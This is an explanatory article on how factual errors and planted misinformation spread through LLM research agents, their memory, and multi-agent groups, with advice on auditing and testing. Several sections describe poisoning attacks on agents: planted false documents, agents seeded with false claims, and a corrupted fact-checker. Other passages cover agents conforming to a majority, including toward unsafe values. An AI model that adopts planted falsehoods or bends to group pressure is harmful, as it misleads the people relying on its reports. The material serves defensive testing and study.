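Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on worked solutions containing different amounts of reflection. The models trained on the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, with later corrections contributing only 0.3 points. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, similarly found that reasoning models gained little from an added review step, although self-correction often raised accuracy.

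Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes this after finding that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger DeepSeek model. Figures from Stav and colleagues only partly support this. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model on both reasoning sets, corrected the smallest share of its errors on the open-ended questions but the second largest on the multiple-choice ones.

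### When the review brings new information

A reviewer can detect an error without being able to correct it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates the two abilities. In its account, the chance of correcting a wrong claim is the chance that the reviewer flags it, multiplied by the chance that the replacement is right:

c = P(flagged) × P(replacement is right)

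If the reviewer only flags a false claim, the model has to produce the replacement from what it learned in training. For an obscure fact that it never learned, the probability of producing a correct replacement is close to zero, so better detection brings almost no improvement.

Suppose the pump agent's reviewer flags 60 percent of wrong pressure ratings. Without the data sheet, the agent replaces a flagged figure with the right one 5 percent of the time, so c = 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. With the data sheet, it does so 95 percent of the time, so c = 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Telling the agent without the data sheet to flag more figures can't raise c above 0.05, even if the reviewer flags every wrong one, and it will probably lead the agent to replace more of the right ones. The agent could also delete the figure or mark it as unconfirmed. Neither is a correction under the formula, but either would help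 the technician much more than another guess.

A reviewer can also gain outside information through training. Yang, Zeng and colleagues argue in *Beyond Introspection* (2025) that a model's critique of its own answer inherits the biases that produced the answer. In their tests on four sets of questions, GPT-4 was right 86.1 percent of the time. Its own critique lowered this to 83.4 percent, while a small separate critic raised it to 87.9 percent. The researchers had trained the critic on reasoning they had marked right or wrong by checking it against known answers. This training gave the critic evidence about which kinds of reasoning tend to fail, which GPT-4 lacked when it judged itself. The critic's advantage was modest, though, and GPT-4, which is now several generations old, did benefit from its own critique on one of the four sets.

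New information helps only if it is better than what the agent already has. Llama 3.2 solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems unaided. Reitich then showed it solutions written by Mistral, a model that was much worse at these problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. When Reitich gave Mistral Llama's solutions instead, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35 to 85 percent.

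A research agent gets much of its new information from the web, where other pages may repeat the first mistake. A separate check with a search tool may still catch errors the writer missed, as it did with the planted documents in tests by Zhu and colleagues. But the researchers had kept only documents that every model caught, so the tests don't show how often such checks succeed.

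## How errors pass into notes, memory and other agents

During a review, the pages the agent has read may still be in its context window. Once a claim moves into a summary, a memory file or a message to another agent, the next step often receives only the sentence stating the claim, without the pages it came from.

### What a note leaves out

Suppose the pump agent notices that its pages give different figures and writes in its working notes: "Reseller and two other sites give 9 bar, maker's data sheet gives 6 bar, not resolved." Later the context window fills up and the model condenses the notes. Because the task was to find the maximum pressure, the summary keeps only "Maximum pressure 9 bar." The new note omits the sources, the 6 bar figure and the agent's uncertainty.

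The later review can pass because the 6 bar figure is missing. The source is missing too, so nobody can reopen the page, and without the words "not resolved", the agent taking the next step has no particular reason to search again.

Even a small chance of losing a claim's source at each handover adds up. Suppose each handover keeps the source 90 percent of the time. A claim that passes from a web page to an extracted note, then to a summary, a memory file and a second agent goes through four handovers, so it keeps its source with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. About a third of such claims reach the second agent without a source, and later steps can't restore it from the text they have.

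Memory makes this worse because agents often load their stored notes before they search. If the technician returns three months later to ask for a relief valve, the model reads "Maximum pressure 9 bar" before it opens any page and may never look up the pressure.

A second agent is in much the same position. When the first agent writes "The pump is rated for 9 bar, find a suitable valve", the second receives the rating as part of its assignment. It has good reason to accept the rating, since dividing the work would save nothing if every agent rechecked what the others had done.

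### Context poisoning

Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes a Gemini agent that an independent developer set up to play the video game Pokémon, with written goals and summaries to carry it through a very long run. When misinformation about the game got into both the goals and the summaries, a problem Google calls context poisoning, it could take a long time to remove, and the model kept pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals.

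One case began when Gemini confused two versions of the game. In the original, the player gets past a guard by giving him a drink from a vending machine, but in a later remake the guard wants tea. Gemini was playing the original but spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in that version.

That error came from training, but after the first step a retrieved error could persist in the same way. The pump agent might have 9 bar in its summary, in its plan ("find a valve for 9 bar") and in its list of completed tasks. If someone corrects only the summary, the model will write the next summary from a plan that still assumes 9 bar, and the error may return.

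The Pokémon run shows that context poisoning happens in a real agent, but it was not a controlled experiment and doesn't measure how often this happens. The game also gave Gemini constant feedback because the guard never moved, whereas a research agent that reports a wrong pressure limit for a pump gets no such feedback until someone runs the pump.

### Memory built from earlier answers

Some agents store whole jobs, each consisting of a request and the agent's solution. When a similar request arrives, the software retrieves the closest old jobs and puts them in the context window as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents. One answered questions about health records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini and started with a small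 stock of examples. The researchers then varied which new jobs each agent stored:

| New jobs stored | Health records, correct | Driving, successful | Network attacks, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for health records and driving, and made almost no difference for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more closely a request resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembles the stored answer, whether or not that answer is right. The health agent's accuracy was 13 percent, so about 2,000 of the 2,411 records in its memory must have been wrong by the end.

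The filter with the best results compares each answer with the known correct one, which a working agent doesn't have. A more realistic filter uses a model to judge the answers. This helped a great deal with health records, but the driving agent still did worse than if it had stored nothing.

A small calculation shows how a memory can decline. Suppose an agent solves 90 percent of its tasks when the example it retrieves is right and 30 percent when the example is wrong. If a share x of the records is right, the share of right answers in the next batch is

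x′ = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x)

If the memory starts with no errors, the agent answers 90 percent of the first batch correctly. If it stores every answer and takes its examples from the latest batch, accuracy falls to 84 percent in the second batch and 80 percent in the third, and levels off at 75 percent. A filter that catches half of the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones would raise the final accuracy to about 85 percent.

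#### Rules that come back after deletion

Other agents condense their experience into general rules. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for the way a bad rule can return after it is deleted. The agent retrieves the rule and acts on it, and the software saves a record of what the agent did. When the model later reads that record to extract lessons, it may infer the same bad rule again.

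The pump agent might store the rule "Buying guides give pressure limits most clearly, so check them first." Its next ten jobs would rely on buying guides, and a model asked to learn from those jobs could easily conclude that buying guides are a good source. If an operator deleted the rule, the ten records and any rules derived from them would remain. OWASP's controls for memory include rolling back to an earlier validated state, which would also remove the later entries, but the operator has to know when the bad rule first appeared.

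Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of memory on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They used three models, for nine comparisons in all, and each agent updated its memory over ten rounds. Adding rules to the stored records of past tasks lowered success on new tasks in seven of the nine comparisons. In the worst case, science experiments with Llama-4-Scout, success fell from 20.0 to 7.2 percent. Their own method stores only the records, writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterwards. It beat records alone in all nine comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

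The title overstates these results. Agents that stored only rules still outperformed a basic ReAct agent in all nine comparisons. An imperfect memory was therefore more useful than none, at least on tasks where the agent got automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, which a research agent rarely gets.

The evidence that errors reproduce is also indirect. Wang and colleagues found that earlier rules were associated with later ones. The earlier rule may have caused the later one, but the same model might also draw the same wrong conclusion twice from similar tasks. Like Xiong and colleagues, Wang's team measured task success, so neither study shows how long a stored fact, such as a pressure limit, stays accurate through repeated updates.

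### A chain of three models

Most evidence on groups of agents comes from laboratory tests in which researchers choose the questions and decide what each agent sees. These tests can show which conditions affect the spread of errors, but not how often errors spread in deployed products.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite one another's answers in sequence. Each model received the original question and everything the earlier models had written. The researchers ran 250 chains of two models and 250 chains of three, on ten topics such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split the 1,250 answers into individual claims and scored each claim by comparing it with a list of reference facts and by asking a model to judge it.

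Their amplification factor is the hallucination score at the end of the chain divided by the score at the start, so a value below 1 means the error shrank.

| Chain | Hallucination score, first and last model | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first and last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 0.413, 0.345 | 0.837 | 0.795, 0.790 |
| Three models | 0.422, 0.272 | 0.644 | 0.789, 0.769 |

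On average, then, errors faded, but factual accuracy fell too. The changes to individual claims explain how both happened. From one model to the next, 35.2 percent of the claims were wrong and were corrected, 19.4 percent became less wrong, 21.3 percent stayed wrong, and 7.3 percent got worse. The next model dropped 11.4 percent altogether, and it spoiled or needlessly removed 3.8 percent that had been right.

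Removing claims can lower both the share of false statements and the number of reference facts covered. Suppose a draft contains eight of ten reference facts and four false statements. The next model deletes three of the false statements and one of the facts. The share of false statements falls from 4 in 12 to 1 in 8, but the answer now covers only seven of the ten facts. Vaguer wording can have the same effect. "The pump has a moderate pressure limit" is hard to call false, but it is no use to a technician.

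This explanation fits the claim-level figures, but the paper defines factual accuracy only as agreement with the reference facts and gives no formula. The first model's two scores, 0.422 and 0.789, add up to more than 1, so they can't be the shares of wrong and right claims. A score of 0.272 therefore doesn't mean that 27 percent of the claims were false.

#### Fading, or a different writer?

The drop from 0.422 to 0.272 may have occurred because the last model in the chain scored better than the first. The averages for each model match the averages for each position to six decimal places, so in the main experiment GPT-5.3 must always have written first and LLaMA-3-70B third. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rewriting from the difference between the two models.

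Jamshidi and colleagues also compared different orders, so the same model can be measured in first and last place. GPT-5.3's hallucination score averaged 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last, depending on the order of the other two models, a drop of about a fifth. Its factual accuracy hardly changed, from 0.792 when it wrote first to 0.789 or 0.791 when it wrote last. Some of the fading is therefore probably real, while most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from having LLaMA write the final version. The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind this comparison.

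Errors are relatively easy to correct in these chains because the topics, unlike the limit of a particular pump, are covered in general encyclopedias. A second model has probably learned the right answer and can replace a wrong one. The models also did no searching, so the results show how they treat one another's hallucinations, but not how they would treat a false page they had all read. The paper mentions tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven models but reports no results for them. For comparison, the researchers also gave a single model retrieved documents. It had the highest factual accuracy of any method, at 0.798 in one table and 0.815 in another, which suggests that retrieved documents improved accuracy more than additional models did.

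### Who sees whose output

In a chain, a claim moves in one direction. In many systems, agents exchange answers repeatedly, so a claim can return to the agent that made it. The lead researcher of the chain study examined this arrangement separately. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, put 1,317 factual questions to groups of six agents running on three models. The agents answered in five rounds and could see some of the others' previous answers. In some groups there was an attack:

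| Condition | False claims, round 1 | False claims, round 5 | Published amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.94 or 1.00 |
| Two agents plant matching false claims | 7.1% | 11.2% | 1.12 |
| One agent plants false claims | 8.2% | 14.6% | 1.28 |
| The fact-checking step accepts false claims | 8.9% | 16.4% | 1.45 |

Errors stayed level or shrank slightly without an attack, but grew under one. The worst case was a corrupted fact-checker, which marked false claims as sound, giving the other agents a reason to accept them.

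The size of the growth is uncertain. The paper defines the growth factor as the last round's rate divided by the first round's, but the rates in the table give factors of 1.58, 1.78 and 1.84 for the three attacks, all well above the published ones. The paper also gives two different rates of false claims without an attack, 1.8 percent and 0.6 percent.

Jamshidi then varied how the agents were connected during the attack. The factor was 1.18 when each agent saw only its neighbours in a ring, 1.37 when every agent saw every other, and 1.45 when a few agents served as hubs that most of the others listened to. A lead agent that collects findings and sends them out again is such a hub, so an error that reaches it matters more than one that stays with a single reader.

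However, the finding that well-connected groups spread more errors follows partly from the method. Real models wrote the answers, but a program decided at random whether one agent's answer reached another, with a probability set by a formula. The probability rose with the sender's confidence and the strength of the connection, and fell when the two agents disagreed. The finding agrees with the earlier simulations in which false beliefs spread much further once agents could find one another's articles by web search, but both results come from simulations rather than observations of agents in use.

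#### Following the majority

ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, in which a group of agents chose between options with no reason to prefer one over another. One at a time, each agent saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. The prompts never told the agents to agree, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Most models still tended to pick the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group had made the same choice.

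*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) appears to be an earlier version of the study. It calls the pull towards the popular option the majority force and finds that its strength depends on the model's capability and the size of the group. Suppose 55 percent of the agents have chosen A. If an agent that chooses again picks A 60 percent of the time, A's lead will tend to grow until everyone agrees. If it picks A only 52 percent of the time, the lead will shrink towards an even split. Each model has a critical group size beyond which the pull is too weak to produce agreement. Groups of 1,000 or more still reached agreement with some of the most capable models.

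No option in this experiment was right, so following the majority did no harm. The experiment shows that agents conform, but not that they give up a correct answer to do so. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) mentions two follow-up preprints suggesting that the same mechanism can lead models to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values. If that holds for research agents, an agent that has read the pump's data sheet could switch to 9 bar because three others reported it.

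### Whether the agents hold different evidence

Developers often add agents in the hope that several opinions will be more reliable than one. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* compares this to sending three engineers to check a bridge, where their agreement is evidence because each inspects it independently.

The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose three agents each report a wrong pressure limit 20 percent of the time, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong with probability

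3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If three agents are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If all three copy a figure from the same summary, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, just like one agent. The agents also all agree on the wrong figure, so nothing prompts anyone to check it.

Agents can share an error because they run on the same model or because they read the same pages. *The Cost of Consensus*, a conference paper by Bertalanič and Fortuna, reports that copies of one model that debated an answer amplified errors instead of correcting them, and on hard benchmarks often did worse than a single model working alone. Shehata and Li (2026) report something similar in *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, from 12,804 runs on three benchmarks. In groups dominated by related models, adding agents made wrong courses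 of action more stable without making right ones more likely. Their claim to have proved a law is too strong for an experimental result, but the test was large enough to make the pattern worth taking seriously.

Mixing models may help. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* finds that small biases can grow into a group consensus, and that a more varied group dampens the effect. Jamshidi's results are less encouraging. Under attack, 14.8 percent of claims were false in a group of six GPT-5.3 agents, compared with 10.4 percent for six Qwen agents and 8.8 percent for six DeepSeek agents. A group with two of each had 11.8 percent, which is close to the average of the other three groups, better than GPT-5.3 alone but worse than Qwen or DeepSeek alone.

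Using different models also can't help much if they all read the same false page. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* varies the share of retrieved documents that simulated traders have in common, and reports that shared information leads them to herd. The pump case would probably work the same way. Three agents on three different models could send the same query to the same search engine, receive the same reseller's page first, and all report 9 bar.

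When each agent has different evidence, the group must also combine it, which is difficult. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of an Anthropic report on multi-agent systems, describes tests in which the facts needed for a decision were scattered among several agents. Most groups struggled to combine them. The best group reached about 85 percent accuracy, which was lower than that of a single agent with all the facts. Making agents more sceptical led them to suppress correct objections, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate.

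The right balance therefore depends on what the agents pass on. If the agent that found the data sheet reports only "6 bar", the others see one vote against three. If it passes on the page, with the maker's name and the model number, the others can judge the source as well as count the votes.

### How many agents, and how many rounds

In Jamshidi's groups under attack, the share of false claims rose with more discussion, from 8.2 percent after one round to 11.8 percent after five and 16.1 percent after ten. It also rose with more agents, from 9.4 percent with three to 15.7 percent with twelve. In the chain study, however, a third writer lowered the hallucination score further than a second one had.

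Changing the size of a group can even reverse its choice. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that all ran on the same model and did the same task. According to NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that took part in the work, populations of different sizes could reach opposite outcomes, and some settled on the reverse of what each agent would have chosen alone. A test with three agents may therefore be a poor guide to how thirty will behave.

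Part of the difference between fading and growing errors may be a matter of where they start. Both of Jamshidi's papers model the error at each step as a share α of the previous step's error plus an amount δ of new error:

hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + δ

If α is below 1, the error rate settles at δ / (1 − α), whatever its starting value. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it settles at 0.10. A group that starts with an error rate of 0.40 goes to 0.25, then 0.175, then 0.14, so its amplification factor after three steps is 0.34. A group that starts at 0.02 goes to 0.06, then 0.08, then 0.09, a factor of 4.5. The first group appears to reduce errors and the second to multiply them, although both correct and add errors in the same way. Their factors differ only because their starting error rates differ, so an amplification factor means little unless the starting rate is also known.

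## Testing whether an agent spreads errors

A team can test whether its agent spreads errors by auditing past runs or by planting a known error and tracking it. An audit shows which errors occur in ordinary work and where they start. Planting an error gives a cleaner measure of how often a false claim survives each step, because the team knows which claim to look for.

### How to audit a run

An agent that goes wrong seldom stops with an error message. As *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, it can fail silently and still deliver an answer. The auditor therefore has to work out what happened from the trajectory:

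1. **Record the trajectory.** Save every search query and its results, the text of each page as the agent received it, every version of the notes, each draft and review, and any messages between agents. A link to a page isn't enough, because the page may change.
2. **Split the text into single claims.** Each claim should make sense alone, so replace "it" with the pump's model number. Keep conditions attached. "The seal lasts five years in water below 40 °C" is one claim.
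3. **Check each claim twice.** Compare it with the pages the agent retrieved, and separately with the truth, meaning a measurement or a document with authority on the subject.
4. **Link the claims that depend on one another.** For each claim or planned action, note which earlier claims the agent needed to arrive at it.
5. **Find the first error.** Follow the links back from the wrong conclusion to the earliest false claim. Then correct that claim and run the agent again from that point.

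The run in this table is invented:

| | Claim or action | Does a retrieved page support it? | Is it true? | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The pump's maximum pressure is 9 bar." | Yes, the reseller's listing | No | |
| B | Search for relief valves that open at 9 bar | (an action) | (an action) | A |
| C | "Valve V opens at 9 bar." | Yes, the valve maker's page | Yes | B |
| D | "Valve V will protect the pump." | No | No | A, C |

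An auditor who compares claims only with retrieved pages would flag D and blame the agent's final reasoning, although D follows sensibly from A and C. Comparing claims with the truth also flags A, the original error. C is true, but the agent only looked for such a valve because of A, so a list of false claims would miss A's effect on the search.

Splitting a trajectory into claims can also hide errors. Zhan and colleagues used a model to split their trajectories and told it to leave out speculative statements, such as those containing "may" or "likely". This makes the remaining claims easier to check, but an audit that follows the rule would skip "the pump can probably run at 9 bar", even if the agent dropped "probably" in its next step and relied on the claim.

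The rerun in step 5 needs a comparison because agents vary from run to run. An agent that has noted 9 bar might still write a correct report a quarter of the time, so if the auditor corrects the note and reruns the agent once, a correct report could be luck. To see whether the note made the difference, the auditor can run the agent from that point ten times with the correction and ten times without it.

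Zhan and colleagues had two people label 20 trajectories, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one person needs 1.2 to 2.5 hours to label a trajectory. Checking whether the claims are true would take longer, so a team with limited time should trace only the claims that could hurt someone.

### What DeepHalluBench measures

Zhan and colleagues automated most of this procedure in DeepHalluBench, a benchmark they published in early 2026 and later revised. It has 100 tasks chosen to provoke hallucination. The researchers took 75 from three existing benchmarks, picking tasks on which other research agents had hallucinated heavily. They made the other 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in a solvable question so that no answer satisfies all its conditions.

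The researchers tested research agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. Only the Salesforce agent is open source. For the others, they reconstructed the trajectory from what each product's web page displayed, so they couldn't audit steps that the company didn't display. Grok displayed no intermediate steps, so they had only its final reports and the pages it had retrieved.

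The benchmark sorts errors along two lines: whether they occur in planning or in summarizing, and whether the agent added something wrong or left out something it needed. The scores here come from the first version of the paper:

| Error type | How the score is computed | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim hallucination | Fabricated and misattributed claims, divided by all claims | 22% (Gemini), 32% (Salesforce) |
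| Noise domination | Penalty for relevant evidence the agent retrieved but didn't use, divided by the worst possible penalty | 10% (Salesforce), 48% (Grok) |
| Action hallucination | Actions that are off the subject, redundant or based on an earlier hallucinated claim, divided by all actions | 1.7% (Gemini), 4.6% (OpenAI) |
| Restriction neglect | Conditions in the user's request that no action addressed, divided by all conditions | 4% (OpenAI), 29% (Salesforce) |

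The overall score is the average of the four scores, so it can hide a poor result on one of them. Salesforce's agent had the most hallucinated claims of the six agents, but its low score for noise domination gave it a better average than Perplexity's.

To check a claim in the final report, the software first searches the pages cited for it. If it finds no support there, it searches everything else the agent retrieved. A claim supported only by an uncited page is classed as a misattribution, and one with no support in any retrieved page is classed as a fabrication. Depending on the agent, 9.8 to 15.1 percent of claims were fabrications and 7.5 to 21.4 percent were misattributions. These percentages are based on a total that includes claims from the agent's intermediate steps, so the misattribution rate can't be converted into citation precision.

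These rates are about as large as the checker's own error rate. On two sets of human-labelled claims, the checker was right 95.2 percent of the time for general claims and 87.3 percent for scientific ones. The researchers also told its judge model to choose "supported" in ambiguous cases, which would lower the measured rates. But the checker compares each claim with only the five most relevant passages it finds, so it may count a claim as fabricated when the support is in a sixth. A difference of two or three points between agents therefore means little.

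#### How often hallucinations led to further errors

Zhan and colleagues call planned actions based on an earlier hallucinated claim "relatively rare", at 0.2 to 1.8 percent of all actions. The percentage is low partly because the total includes many actions that had no earlier hallucination to build on. In a run of 155 actions, as in the trajectories that people labelled, 1.8 percent is nearly three actions. The percentage also leaves out false claims derived from other false claims, such as claim D in the invented run.

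The researchers drew a graph for each trajectory, with claims and actions as points and an arrow from each error to any later error that depended on it. They could do this for only three agents. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. In the Salesforce agent, more than 40 percent of errors came in the last third.

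The first third contains 57 percent of source errors, compared with the 33 percent expected from an even spread. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an early error has more steps after it that could build on it, and an error in the last step can't be the source of any other. The arrows between claims are also uncertain, because a model drew them where one false claim implied another. Both claims may instead have come from a page or the model's training, in which case neither caused the other.

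Agents also used more of what they retrieved early in a run than of what they retrieved later, even though the later pages were more relevant on average. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect. In a small test on 20 tasks, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the Salesforce agent, and the pattern hardly changed. This suggests the agent's design contributes to the effect and that a better model won't necessarily remove it.

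The finding that agents favour repeated evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers grouped similar passages and found that the groups an agent used were larger than those it ignored (4.0 passages against 2.5 for Gemini). But they counted a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, which favours larger groups. If an agent had an independent 20 percent chance of using each passage, a group of four would count as used 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) and a single passage 20 percent. The revised paper still finds the preference when it compares groups of nearly equal relevance, but larger groups remain more likely to count as used. The experiment by Schuster and colleagues, which showed models the same table twice, is better evidence that repetition persuades them.

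#### How the 9 bar report would score

DeepHalluBench checks claims only against retrieved pages, so by its standard a report that gives 9 bar and cites the reseller's listing contains no fabrication or misattribution.

The agent's neglect of the data sheet might still raise its score for noise domination. The penalty for ignoring a group of passages is

penalty = size of the group × number of less relevant groups the agent used / relevance rank

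Suppose the search returns five groups, and the agent uses all but the second most relevant. If the ignored group is the maker's data sheet, the penalty is 1 × 3 / 2 = 1.5. If it is the three copied pages, the penalty is three times as large, 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5. Anyone who uses this benchmark to look for retrieved errors therefore has to add a comparison with the truth.

### Whether a model can find the faulty step

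Because audits by people are slow, many teams would like a model to read the trajectory and identify the step that went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models do this. The 693 trajectories came from seven kinds of agent and averaged 7.6 steps. In 443 of them, the agent gave a plausible but wrong final answer. People read the trajectories with help from two models and marked the faulty step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right.

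Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the step in 41.1 percent of cases, compared with 32.7 percent for GPT-5 and 8.7 percent for random guessing. Tool-use errors were the hardest, with an average of 11.6 percent for the five proprietary models. (The paper's introduction gives 11.6 percent as Gemini's score, but the results table lists 14.6 percent for Gemini.) For retrieval errors, which matter most in a research agent, Gemini found 45.1 percent and GPT-5 found 26.8 percent.

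GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3 percent on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on those with eleven or more. Research agents often take far more than eleven steps. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time, and stopping when it reported an error, raised its accuracy from 32.7 to 42.7 percent but used more than three times as many tokens.

The test makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, partly because it leaves out trajectories that were probably easy. Liu and colleagues had four of the models judge every trajectory beforehand and removed those on which all four agreed. Finding the step is also hard for people, whose initial labels agreed on it in only 77.9 percent of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

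*FALAT* (June 2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps much like step 4 of the audit, still missed the exact step at fault in most trajectories. It found that step in 46.0 percent of trajectories from agent systems generated by an algorithm and 29.1 percent of those from systems designed by people. For the systems designed by people, it named the right agent in 73.0 percent of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why naming the agent is easier than finding the step: an agent may act many times in one run, and picking any of its steps counts as correct. The agent's name can be enough for a team to start with. If the error is in the reader agent's work, for example, someone can check that part by hand.

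### Planting an error in the pump case

When a team plants an error, it already knows where the error came from. It is difficult to plant the error in a way that resembles what the agent will meet in use. The team should use a closed collection of pages or add the false page to the search results on its own system. Publishing the page on the open web, as Ray and Germain did with their invented stories, would expose other people's agents to it.

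All figures in this example are invented. A team runs the pump agent 100 times on the same question. The collection contains the maker's data sheet, which gives the pump's limit as 6 bar, and one false page, which gives it as 9 bar. The team then removes the false page and runs the agent another 100 times. The team counts a report as faulty only if it gives 9 bar as the limit, not if it mentions that figure in order to reject it.

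When the collection includes the false page, the search returns it in 80 runs. The agent writes 9 bar into its notes in 40 of those, the figure remains after review in 34, and it appears in the final report in 30. Without the false page, 2 of the 100 reports give 9 bar, perhaps because the agent mistook a test pressure for the operating limit.

The survival rate at each stage is the number of runs that still contain the error divided by the number that contained it one stage earlier:

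| Stage | Runs | Survival | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns the false page | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71 to 87% |
| The notes contain 9 bar | 40 of 80 | 50% | 39 to 61% |
| The figure survives review | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71 to 93% |
| The figure reaches the report | 30 of 34 | 88% | 73 to 95% |
| All stages together | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22 to 40% |

The last column gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, calculated by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. The ranges get wider towards the end because fewer runs remain. The biggest drop clearly comes at note-taking, where half of the exposed runs leave the false figure out. The review removes it from only 6 of 40 runs. The ranges for the review and the final writing overlap almost completely, so it is impossible to tell which filters better.

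The effect of the false page is the difference between the two sets of runs, 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points. Its uncertainty is about

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.094

so the page causes between 19 and 37 more faulty reports per 100 runs. The sample threat entry for the pump suggested only 20 runs. If all 20 came out right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, because an agent that fails 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 runs in a row. After 100 clean runs, the same calculation gives a limit of 3 percent.

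These numbers apply to one question about one pump. To learn about the agent in general, the team has to vary the task, and runs of the same task tend to come out alike. Suppose it uses 20 tasks with five runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. The 100 runs then carry as much information as

100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 33

independent ones, and a failure rate of 30 percent has an uncertainty of about 16 points either way instead of 9. A hundred different tasks with one run each would give a better estimate of the average, though they wouldn't show how much a single task varies.

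#### More false claims in fewer runs

The number of false claims can grow even as fewer runs contain the original error. At the note-taking stage, 40 runs contain the error, and at the end 30 do. But a report that accepts 9 bar may also recommend a relief valve that opens at 9 bar, or conclude that the pump can stand a 90-metre column of water. If the 30 faulty reports contain 2.5 false claims each on average, they contain 75 in total, compared with 40 original errors.

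| What the team wants to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a run that retrieved the page end in a faulty report? | 30 / 80 | 38% |
| Do fewer runs contain the error at the end than after note-taking? | 30 / 40 | 0.75 |
| Are there more false claims at the end than after note-taking? | 75 / 40 | 1.88 |
| Are there more false claims in the reports than false pages retrieved? | 75 / 80 | 0.94 |

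The last three results are all amplification factors, and two of them are below 1. None of the three is wrong, but a factor below 1, like the one for chains of three models, is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and at which step they started.

The number of faulty reports matters most to the technician, because one wrong pressure limit is enough to damage the pump. The number of false claims matters more to whoever has to clean up afterwards, since each of the 75 may have gone into a memory file or another agent's instructions. A false claim repeated within a report, such as 9 bar in both the summary and the conclusion, should count once. Otherwise, long reports will appear to spread more errors than short ones.

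### How a test can mislead

Leaving out the control is the easiest mistake to avoid. Without the second set of 100 runs as a control, the team would blame the planted page for all 30 faulty reports. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, no report reached the false conclusion unless a planted document supported it, so the documents' effect was clear. They also reran any run in which a tool had failed. If they had counted those runs as ones in which the agent resisted the falsehood, the agent could have looked careful only because its search service was unreliable.

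A further control replaces the false page with one in the same style that gives the correct figure. If the agent still does worse than with the data sheet alone, the extra page is distracting it, whatever the page contains.

The result also depends on when the error enters. In the same tests, when a false document arrived before the research began, the research agent WebThinker adopted its conclusion in 27.7 percent of reports, and another agent, DeerFlow, did so in 53.3 percent. When the document arrived just before the final write-up, the rates were 87.7 and 83.3 percent. WebThinker's lower rate in the first case apparently came from having more chances to lose or replace the document along the way, rather than from being better at rejecting false documents. Planting errors only at the start would not have revealed this.

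How authoritative the page looks also matters. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54 percent of reports when the document seemed to come from a prestigious institution, but in 8 percent when the source had little authority. Neither figure would be a good estimate for a reseller's listing, so the team should model its false page on the pages its agent actually finds. To compare several agents, the team should give them all the same false page, as *SafeSearch* does.

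#### Tasks and runs chosen for difficulty

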